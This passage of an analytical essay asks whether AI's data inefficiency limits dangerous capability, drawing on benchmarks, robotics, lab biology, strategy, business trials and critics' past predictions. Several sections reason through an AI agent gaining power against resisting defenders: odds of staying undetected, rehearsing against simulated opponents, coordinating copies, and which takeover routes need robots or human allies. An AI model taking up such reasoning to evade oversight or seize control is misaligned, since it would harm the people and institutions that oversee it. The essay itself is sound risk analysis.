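AI agents also seem to perform much worse inside companies than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's results from a general index of model ability gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. According to Naam, this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's own research and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

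That ratio is doubtful because Naam converts one benchmark into another and some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. A simpler comparison still shows a large difference. OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure.

The efficiency gap may explain part of this difference. METR compares models with skilled people who are new to the project. OpenAI's researchers have spent months or years learning its code and what their colleagues have already tried. A model has to get all of that from its prompt and whatever notes it can read. The longer people work at a job, the more knowledge they gain that the model may not have, and sceptics think a dangerous agent would need to learn in this way.

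An agent trying to gain power against resistance would face a harder learning problem, because it would have to work for months among people who change their defences in response to it. It could not replay the same week a thousand times, and each mistake might expose it. Suppose every failed attempt has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders. An agent that learns what it needs from two failures then has a 64% chance of staying hidden. The chance falls to 11% for an agent that needs ten failures, and to almost zero for one that needs a hundred. Amortisation doesn't help much, because developers could not have trained the agent in advance on defences that didn't exist yet.

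This is the best case for premise 4, but it has gaps. An agent could rehearse against simulated opponents, as game-playing programs do, though the simulation would have to predict people well. It could write notes and share them with thousands of copies of itself. It also might not need months. HAWK was never widely used, but an agent that found a serious weakness as quickly in a widely used system could do a lot of damage before its opponents adapted. A human criminal or government could supply the judgement that the agent lacked.

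One commenter on Knoche's essay expects that enlarging today's models about a hundredfold would probably produce general intelligence, but of a "hobbled" kind that learns deep skills slowly and does not quickly lead to superintelligence. On that view, the efficiency gap would delay the danger but not prevent it.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The two sides expect different results from tests that nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to run.

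| Test | If danger requires efficient learning | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Success on in-house work, compared with benchmark tasks of the same length | The difference persists or grows | The difference shrinks as models improve |
| Months in the same unfamiliar job | People keep improving and models level off | Models with good notes keep up |
| A contest with people who keep changing tactics | Models fall behind after each change | Models recover about as fast as people |

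Only the first has much data so far. Naam argues that the difference is growing, because OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. On the other hand, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Both results can be true, because raising the success rate from half of tasks to four fifths may require fixing a different set of failures. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed another third, so repeated attempts would not have helped with the tasks it failed.

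The second and third tests would be more informative about premise 4. They would need to use material absent from the training data, give people and models the same information, and run long enough for learning on the job to matter. A company could start with the second test by giving agents and new employees the same in-house tasks and comparing how much each group improves over six months.

### Inefficient learners doing AI research

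According to Patel, AI companies plan to handle jobs that require learning on the spot by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem. If this works, current models can be dangerous without learning efficiently themselves, as long as they are good enough to help solve that problem.

The search for a more sample-efficient learning algorithm suits current models in one respect, because candidates can be checked automatically with little compute. An agent could train thousands of variants on a small fixed corpus, as in the NanoGPT Slowrun contest, and keep the ones that predict unseen text best. Testing whether an idea still works at frontier scale takes much more compute, and small-scale gains may not last. The benefit of pretraining on artificial data, for example, disappeared by a billion tokens.

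Agents already do a substantial part of AI research. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings used to calculate the figure came from Claude itself.

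People still make most of the important decisions. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. By November this had begun to change. Researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining uses far more text than any other stage of training, so a more efficient method could save the most text there. The same researchers complained that the agents had poor research judgement.

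METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best estimate of the overall effect. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.

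A speed-up of this size would shorten any forecast based on the past pace of research. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gave a median wait of nine years for an advance as large as the transformer. At 1.9 times the speed, the same research would take less than five years. But METR measured progress on benchmarks, which may come mostly from improving known methods. If finding a new learning method depends on the kind of judgement that agents lack, they could speed up that search much less.

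### A sudden jump on modest hardware

Byrnes finds the sample-efficiency gap worrying because he takes the brain as proof that a much better learning algorithm exists. He guesses that with such an algorithm, one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train a human-level system.

If he is right, the discovery could have very large effects quickly. Companies have already built data centres for today's wasteful methods, and one with 100,000 comparable chips could run about 100,000 such systems at once. These systems could learn from existing books, code and video without waiting for new data. Recent progress has been visible partly because it required years of collecting data and building larger models. An efficient learner could skip most of that, so its developers and everyone else might get little warning.

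Knoche replies that learning more from each example usually takes more compute, so training would need at least a thousand times as much as Byrnes guesses. The commenter who expects a "hobbled" general intelligence adds that even if one chip had enough memory, it might need years or decades to train a system to an adult level.

Knoche is less confident about running a system after training. A finished model might fit on one gaming chip, but it probably could not improve itself much there, because continued learning would take far more compute than ordinary use. Byrnes's guess rests mainly on his view of the brain, and experiments on saving data cannot refute it. However, nobody has yet found a method that greatly reduces the need for both data and compute.

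If Knoche is right, a lone hobbyist could not train such a system, but a large company could still make a sudden jump, since it can easily afford a thousand gaming chips or even a hundred thousand. New methods can also spread fast. The same commenter notes that reinforcement learning with automatic checks became central to training every frontier model in 2025 alone, and thinks a prototype of a better learner could reach frontier scale within a year.

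Premise 3 is therefore not reassuring on its own. Someone who believes that an ingredient is missing must also argue that systems without it are not dangerous, and that neither human nor AI researchers will find it soon. The larger the gap, the stronger the second argument needs to be, because closing a millionfold gap would change far more than closing a tenfold one.

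## Fields where data are scarce

Training an inefficient learner on an enormous amount of data works only if somebody can get the data. Data are scarce in fields that have some or all of four features. There may be few records of the work, which leaves a model little to imitate. Trials may be slow or expensive, which limits how much the model can practise. Results may be hard to check, so that practice brings no reliable reward. Finally, conditions may change or opponents may adapt, so that old data go out of date and training in advance helps less.

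Suppose a learner needs n trials, each trial takes time t, and m trials can run at once. Learning then takes

$$T = \frac{n\,t}{m}$$

The table applies this to some rough, invented figures.

| Kind of trial | Length | Trials at once | Time for 100 trials | Time for 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a program | 1 second | 1,000 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| A robot folding a shirt | 5 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
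| A laboratory experiment | 2 weeks | 100 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| A national election | 4 years | 1 | 400 years | 40,000 years |

A hundredfold gap in sample efficiency hardly matters in programming, where data are plentiful, but in a laboratory it turns two weeks of experiments into about four years. The robot appears to learn quickly only because the table covers a single task, and learning to fold shirts teaches it little about plumbing.

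### Robotics

An AI system would need people at least until robots could repair power lines, run chip factories and replace parts in data centres, often in unfamiliar buildings. Text on the web describes such work but does not record the movements involved, so developers collect recordings, often by having a person steer a robot by remote control.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movement, about as long as a teenager has been awake. The ratio of the model's hours to a teenager's is therefore far smaller than the ratio of the words a language model is trained on to the words a person encounters, but the robot still can't do most of what a teenager can. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the model succeeded 57.4% of the time, almost 11 percentage points better than any earlier method.

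Several companies now pay people to film themselves working, because a head-mounted camera is much cheaper than a robot. Yi Yuqin (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, describes a Chinese seamstress who earns an extra 10 yuan an hour, less than two dollars, for wearing one. The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years from up to 600,000 people. Figure, an American robot maker, has an app that pays users for video, and they have uploaded 37.5 million clips. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reports that men and women across India are filming their housework. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports that Memories.ai, a startup that buys such video from gig workers, told Fortune that its customers include three frontier AI labs.

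Robots already do well in familiar conditions at tasks they have trained on. *H-VLA* (2026) compares a new model with π0, an older one from the company Physical Intelligence, on a real two-armed robot.

| Test conditions | H-VLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 83% |
| Objects in unfamiliar positions | 83% | 31% |
| Unfamiliar scenes or objects | 66% | 44% |

The new model performs much better when someone moves the objects, so better design can make up for some missing data. Entirely new tasks are harder. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded in about 24% of attempts at tasks outside its training. It sometimes closed a microwave but failed to close a laptop. Even on its training tasks, its success rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

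Like Byrnes, Dwarkesh Patel points out that people quickly learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control. He adds that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. The person already has years of practice with their own hands, so the hours they spend learning to operate the robot measure only the additional data they need. But the comparison shows that the hardware is not the main obstacle, at least for jobs that a person can do through the same robot.

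Video of people helps somewhat. Yi reports that Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, and that the model's average progress through 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. But video does not show how hard a hand is gripping, and a robot's hand differs from a person's. The German startup microagi has workers wear cameras and gloves with sensors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots*. It uses the recordings to teach existing models one job in one customer's factory, which is much narrower than general skill. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* notes that EgoScale, another project that trained on human video, still needed matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by more training on robots.

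Extra pretraining also helps. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), it raised a robot's score on long tasks with unfamiliar objects from 47.5% to 82.5%, though with only ten attempts per task. Simulation has worked well for walking but less well for handling cloth, food and cables, which are hard to simulate accurately. Robots can also learn within a session. The model in *RoboDemo* (2026) watches a demonstration of a task it has never trained on and then attempts it. It did better than most models that received only written instructions, but worse than one pretrained on many pairs of human videos and robot movements. As with language models, learning within a session seems to depend on a lot of earlier data.

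### Laboratory biology

A system that could cause harm through biology would have to get experiments to work, either with its own equipment or by guiding a person. Much of the skill this takes is tacit, learned by practice and seldom written down. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* observes that everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from published figures may miss. A model that learns from papers may also miss them, because papers leave most of them out.

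Language models do very well on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of these tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also taken. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

The largest trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different result. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The best estimate is that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times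 as likely, but the range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a large benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing someone do the work conveys things that text does not.

Lack of hand skill does not explain the whole result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

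The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is also more confident that AI helps. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that in AISI's internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success. AISI has not published enough detail to explain the difference.

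People also disagree about how long the missing skills take to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" lumps together basic techniques, which take days or weeks to learn, and expert judgement, which takes years. They consider inexperience a weak defence because many students learn the basic techniques. They think a shortage of written records delays a determined person but does not stop them.

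Expert judgement is still hard for AI. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents private laboratory records up to the point of a real decision and asked them what to do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past results well but seldom chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The criteria were based on what each laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

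Automation could replace some of the manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents plan experiments and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it and handled some of its faults. It worked only with DNA and related molecules, not with living cells.

Data from laboratory trials are also scarce. An organiser of one trial, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Evidence about what AI can do in a laboratory is therefore usually out of date by the time it appears.

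### Strategy against opponents

To seize power or win a war, an AI system would have to predict how rivals, allies and the public would react to moves that nobody had tried in quite the same circumstances. The standard list of wars between states has fewer than 100 entries for the two centuries after 1816. The United States has held 60 presidential elections, only 19 of them since television became important. Nobody can rerun these wars or elections with a different strategy.

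Such small numbers make it very hard to learn from wins and losses alone. Suppose a new campaign strategy raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, a fair comparison with the old strategy needs about

$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 384$$

contests with each, or about 3,000 years of presidential elections.

Campaigns can get quicker feedback from polls and from testing messages on thousands of people, so data are much less scarce for persuasion than for strategy. AISI reports that models are becoming more persuasive. Businesses likewise get daily feedback on prices, but very little on whether to buy a rival.

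AI systems can practise strategy by playing games. Meta's Cicero (2022) learned Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, partly from about 125,000 games that people had played online. It finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. But real diplomacy has no comparable archive, and it lacks fixed rules and an agreed way of scoring results.

Practice against simulated opponents can also leave weaknesses that a real opponent will find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which had learned Go from millions of games against itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, using a strategy that loses to ordinary human players. Amateurs could learn the strategy and beat KataGo too. Researchers later tried several defences, but newly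 trained attackers beat them all. If self-play leaves such weaknesses in a game with perfect information and simple rules, it is unlikely to prepare a system fully for politics.

However, people also have little data in these fields. Human sample efficiency is an advantage only if people learn well from a few cases, and the evidence that they do so in politics is thin. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting political forecasts from experts and found that the experts did worse than simple statistical rules. An AI system would only need to be a better strategist than its opponents, and it could draw on far more history than any general has read. It could also take advice from human allies who know the other people involved.

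### Running an organisation

To gain lasting influence, an AI system would have to manage money, staff and suppliers for months or years, remember what it had promised, and notice problems that develop slowly. Companies keep most records of this work private, and it may take years to learn whether a decision was good.

Researchers have mostly tested this with simulated shops. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave an agent one vending machine to stock and price. Each step was easy, but performance often got worse over time. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and some never recovered. *AutoVend* (2026) is a harder version with 20 machines, 1,372 products and 180 days of trading. The agent starts with no sales history, so it has to learn what customers want while trading.

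Real customers are less predictable. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and partly because it sold metal cubes at a loss. Newer models with better record-keeping software later made the shop mostly profitable. But when the Wall Street Journal tried the system in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock. These trials were small and used models that are now more than a year old, but they still show how much worse an agent can do when the people around it try to exploit it.

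METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much agents still have to improve. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, 37 times the longest horizon METR has measured. At the current rate of doubling, horizons would reach 1,000 hours in about 19 months, but only if progress on METR's tasks carries over to management, which sceptics doubt.

Agents can partly make up for this inexperience. Accounting and contract law work much the same way in most firms, so a model can learn them from text. Notes help an agent keep track of its commitments, and a human manager can deal with people. Relying on a human manager makes a system less independent but not necessarily less dangerous, since the manager may share its aims or not know what they are.

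### Which harms depend on scarce data

The harm that depends most on these fields is a permanent takeover by AI without human help. It would require strategy to defeat opposition, management to stay in control and robots to keep the electricity on. Seizing a government with the help of human supporters would require strategy and organisation, but not robots. A biological attack would require laboratory skill, which a person could supply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

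Cyberattacks depend much less on skills for which data are scarce. Code is plentiful, and an agent can test an attack on its own copy of a program in seconds. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Carrying out a whole attack was harder, and RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found little evidence that 2025 models helped people do it. However, those models are much weaker than the ones that now find flaws in cryptography. A long campaign inside a well-guarded network would still require some strategy, unlike a quick attack. Large-scale fraud and the automation of AI research also have plenty of data and quick feedback, so neither requires human-like sample efficiency.

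## The record of the critique's predictions

Researchers have warned since at least 1992 that neural networks need too many examples, so some of their predictions are now old enough to check. The critique combines three claims, and some could be right while others are wrong. The measurement claim is that machines need far more data than people do. The task claim is that machines will not manage certain tasks until somebody adds a new ingredient. The forecast is that general or dangerous AI is therefore far off.

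### Handwriting and built-in structure

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, put the critique in mathematical form. Suppose a learner trains many times, each time on a different sample of the same size. For one input, let r be the right answer, f the learner's answer after one of these runs, and f̄ its average answer over all of them. Then

$$\text{average of }(f-r)^2 = (\bar f-r)^2 + \text{average of }(f-\bar f)^2$$

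The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A learner with strong built-in assumptions gives much the same answer whichever sample it gets, but that answer will be wrong if the assumptions are wrong. A learner with few assumptions can fit almost anything, so its answers vary with the sample, and it needs more examples before they become consistent. Faster computers do not make up for a shortage of examples.

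Geman and colleagues thought that for a task such as reading any legible handwriting, in any style, size or lighting, a large enough training set "exists only in theory". The alternative was to "prewire the important generalizations", which they illustrated with handwritten digits. A neural network did about as well as a simple program that compared images pixel by pixel and copied the label of the nearest match. The program made significantly fewer errors when they changed its measure of similarity to how far one image had to bend to fit the other.

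The critique's claim about tasks held up for nearly three decades. The network that made deep learning famous in 2012 learned to recognise objects from about a million pictures, but it still relied on convolution, a prewired structure. Then *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) showed that a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images could match the best convolutional networks if it first trained on up to 300 million pictures. This meant that, with enough data, a network could learn most of what engineers had been wiring in.

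### Frostbite and unfamiliar letters

Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that people learn quickly because they build models of how things work, starting from an early grasp of physics and other minds. They also set two challenges for machines.

In the Characters Challenge, a machine sees one drawing of an unfamiliar letter and has to recognise other drawings of the letter, draw new ones, break it into strokes and invent more letters in the same style. Lake's own stroke-drawing program had already matched people at recognition. In a 2019 progress report, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum found that neural networks had become much better at recognition but had improved less at the other tasks.

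The Frostbite Challenge uses the Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. An improved Atari agent reached 83% of a professional player's score after 924 hours of play, but less than 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and then scored 3,520 and 4,060 points after playing for about five minutes themselves. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, scored less than a third of either person's score after almost two hours of play.

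The challenge also requires flexibility. A person who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, die as fast as possible, or beat a friend narrowly to avoid embarrassing them. The agents of 2016 would have needed retraining for each new goal. Users can at least give a language model such a goal in words.

One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the network starts from nothing while the person has years of experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because a machine meant to learn like a person should also bring rich knowledge to each new task. They allowed that networks might acquire this knowledge from earlier tasks instead of from their designers. Networks now do roughly that through pretraining, so the verdict on their claim about the tasks depends on whether pretraining counts as the missing ingredient or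 whether that ingredient had to be built-in knowledge of physics and psychology. They made no forecast about general AI, and said their article had little bearing on systems not modelled on people.

### Marcus's wall

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus listed ten problems with the method, starting with "data hungry". He suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and that artificial general intelligence would also require other tools, such as programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares his list of problems to a survey by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised an earlier generation of AI.

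Marcus's examples are specific enough to check. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can say at once whether they have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition like this. In 2020, GPT-3 could use invented words after being given their definitions. He also thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now answer such questions easily.

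He proposed four challenges for the field:

- **Answering open-ended questions about any text, podcast or video.** Models now do this routinely for text.
- **Passing an eighth-grade science test.** In 2019 Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, got more than 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's exam.
- **Learning games in a way that carries over to other games.** The best models can now learn unfamiliar grid games about as quickly as people, but they do worse at fast visual ones.
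- **Building a tent or an IKEA shelf from the instructions.** Robots still can't do this reliably with unfamiliar parts in an unfamiliar room.

Marcus also considered training networks without labels by having them predict what comes next, a remedy that deep learning's pioneers favoured. He expected the resulting systems to still need large amounts of data and saw no progress there towards open-ended inference. Language models, which learn this way, need more data than any other systems yet built, as he expected, but he was wrong about inference, because they can draw inferences that no system could in 2018.

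### Efficiency as a definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) made sample efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill with the same amount of experience, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent.

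Efficiency is a ratio, so the data gap between people and machines is a matter of degree and can shrink. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) goes too far in concluding from the definition that the gap is "a difference in kind rather than degree".

Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach his ARC puzzles. He thought a solver might search for short programs in a language with basic human concepts coded in by hand, and that building this language was critical to progress on general AI. OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of ARC in 2024 without any such language. Chollet also suggested that a machine at human level on ARC could learn nearly the range of tasks that people can, though he called this "highly speculative". This suggestion was too optimistic, since o3 came nowhere near that range.

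In Smithsonian magazine's *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* (2019), Alison Gopnik argued that until researchers explain how children learn so much from so little, the best AI will be "unable to compete with the average human four-year-old". In her laboratory, even 18-month-olds can work out from one or two demonstrations that a music box plays only when two matching blocks sit on it. She also saw little basis for apocalyptic fears about AI. Models now far outdo four-year-olds at language and reasoning, though no robot explores a playroom as well as a child.

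Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, made a narrower criticism of how researchers rank models. Google's T5 model had come within a point of untrained people on a set of language tests and had beaten the earlier BERT model by more than 20 points. But T5 differed from BERT mainly in scale, so a ranking that ignored the amount of training data would never reward a model for learning from less. Linzen proposed rankings with fixed training sets, some below 100 million words, and BabyLM later set up much the same thing. He suggested that large transformers might work well only with far more text than people get, which BabyLM's results have largely ruled out for grammar. He also said models needed extensive instruction for each new task, but that same month OpenAI published GPT-3's results on tasks with only a few examples.

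### Two recent versions

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He said that a student who also did well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever predicted that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. Models have improved enormously since then, but developers changed training methods and software as well as scale, so the improvement doesn't show whether he was right. He thinks people prove that better learning is possible, and he founded a company to build it.

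In a June 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Patel made the critique's most concrete economic prediction, that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He expects AI to make engineers more valuable by complementing their work. He did not say whether demand means jobs, vacancies or pay, so a bet on it would need clearer terms.

The result will also provide little evidence about sample efficiency. Suppose AI cuts the human time per software project by four fifths. Demand for engineers then rises if the number of projects grows more than fivefold and falls if it grows less. The number of projects people want depends on the price of software, not on how many examples the model trained on.

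### The scores

In the table, "failed" means that machines did what the critic thought they could not do without a new ingredient, or that the general claim behind the example was wrong.

| Critic | Machines need far more data | Tasks need a new ingredient | General or dangerous AI is far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geman and colleagues, 1992 | Borne out: image transformers needed up to 300 million pictures | Failed by 2020, when data replaced most built-in structure in vision | Not claimed |
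| Lake and colleagues, 2016 | Borne out: agents starting from scratch still trailed people at Frostbite in 2024 | Undecided: pretraining may be the ingredient | Not claimed |
| Marcus, 2018 | Borne out: training sets have kept growing | Failed for science questions (2019) and verbal definitions (2020), undecided for assembling furniture | Undecided: no date given |
| Chollet, 2019 | Borne out at the time, but no longer true of short grid games by September 2026 | Failed in December 2024, when o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC test | Not claimed |
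| Smithsonian magazine (Gopnik), 2019 | Borne out: robots still need huge numbers of demonstrations in 2026 | Failed for language and reasoning, undecided for physical exploration | Undecided: no date given |
| Linzen, 2020 | Borne out: the ratio of words has grown about 190-fold since T5 | Failed for much of grammar by 2024 | Not claimed |
| Sutskever, 2025 | Borne out for lasting skills, less so within a session | Undecided: nobody has tested scale separately | Not claimed |
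| Dwarkesh Patel, 2026 | Borne out, though a millionfold is high for disclosed models | Undecided until 2028 | Not claimed |

Most of the people who documented the gap in sample efficiency never drew the reassuring conclusion from it. Marcus and Gopnik came closest to doing so, but neither gave a date, so only the arrival of general AI could prove them wrong. Yarrow Bouchard did give a date, the end of 2032.

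### Why the task claims failed

The critics observed that networks need a great deal of data and concluded that networks would fail, usually without stating their assumption that the data would not be available. Marcus came close to stating it. He granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but pointed out that real data are never infinite, although networks did not need infinite data to succeed.

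| Model | Date | Words of training text | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 3.3 billion | 33 |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 13 billion | 130 |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 28 billion | 280 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 130 billion | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4's larger model | 2026 | 25 trillion | 250,000 |

The first four rows are Linzen's estimates. Training sets grew about 40-fold in the year before he wrote, and nearly 200-fold after that.

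Pretraining on so much text also turned many new tasks into familiar ones. Marcus's 1997 experiment helps explain how. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks learned to output 0 as the last digit and copied 15 as 14. Marcus concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them.

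That may still be true, but a developer can work around this by adding odd numbers to the training set. Pretraining broadens the training data in the same way, on a vast scale. Marcus asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes and wrote, "No training set will tell us that," but the web text used in pretraining includes an enormous amount of advice on repairing bicycles.

Reinforcement learning then gave models practice data that no person had written. Chollet had recommended that tests avoid tasks for which developers can generate data at will. He believed ARC puzzles were hard to generate, but computers turned out to be able to generate and check them easily.

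These changes gave machines more examples, or let them generate their own, without requiring them to learn more from each one. This is why the critics are still right that deep learning needs more data than people do, but were wrong that it couldn't learn certain tasks. Their predictions have held up better where developers can't easily get more data. Nobody has yet built Marcus's furniture-building robot. He also warned that deep learning would cope less well with politics and economics than with Go, because the rules in those two fields keep changing.

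### Promises from the other side

Optimists have also predicted poorly, especially on dates. Chollet recalls that Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, hoped in 1973 that progress in chess would bring progress in many other mental abilities. The research produced very good chess programs but not the broader progress he hoped for.

In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person "less than one second of thought", either now or in the near future. Marcus replied that machines could not even reliably understand a sentence. Facebook launched a general-purpose assistant called M in 2015 but soon cut it back to a few simple jobs such as calendar entries. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps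 ten, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

Self-driving cars are the best-known case. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis the following year. Neither happened. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Arizona in 2020 and has expanded since, so driverless service was possible but took longer than Musk predicted. A car's average performance improves long before it can handle rare situations, which supply few examples to learn from. A sceptic who reasoned from sample efficiency would have made a better forecast than Musk.

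But Marcus also warned that if driverless cars disappointed, the field might suffer a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. The cars disappointed for years, but investment in AI grew anyway.

### Moved tests or better tests

A critic who responds to a machine passing a test by producing a harder one can look like a cheat. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the pattern as a chorus of critics who respond to each success by saying "that's not thinking". ARC seems to fit this pattern, since its designers released a second version in 2025, soon after o3 did well on the first, and a third in 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that because ARC ties general intelligence so closely to one class of puzzle, it may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

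Chollet answered the charge before anyone had solved his test. He argued that playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have used a general ability to learn the game. A chess program's skill is weaker evidence because it may have come from the programmers' intelligence or from unlimited practice. In 2019 he also listed weaknesses in ARC, including that it might be open to shortcuts and that it marked each answer simply right or wrong. He suggested letting the solver ask for new examples and scoring it by how much feedback it needed.

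The third version works much like that. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of actions as a single stand-in for data, time, compute and risk, and defines success in advance as matching people's efficiency in games the system has never seen. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, although it measures efficiency by cost, not by the number of examples.

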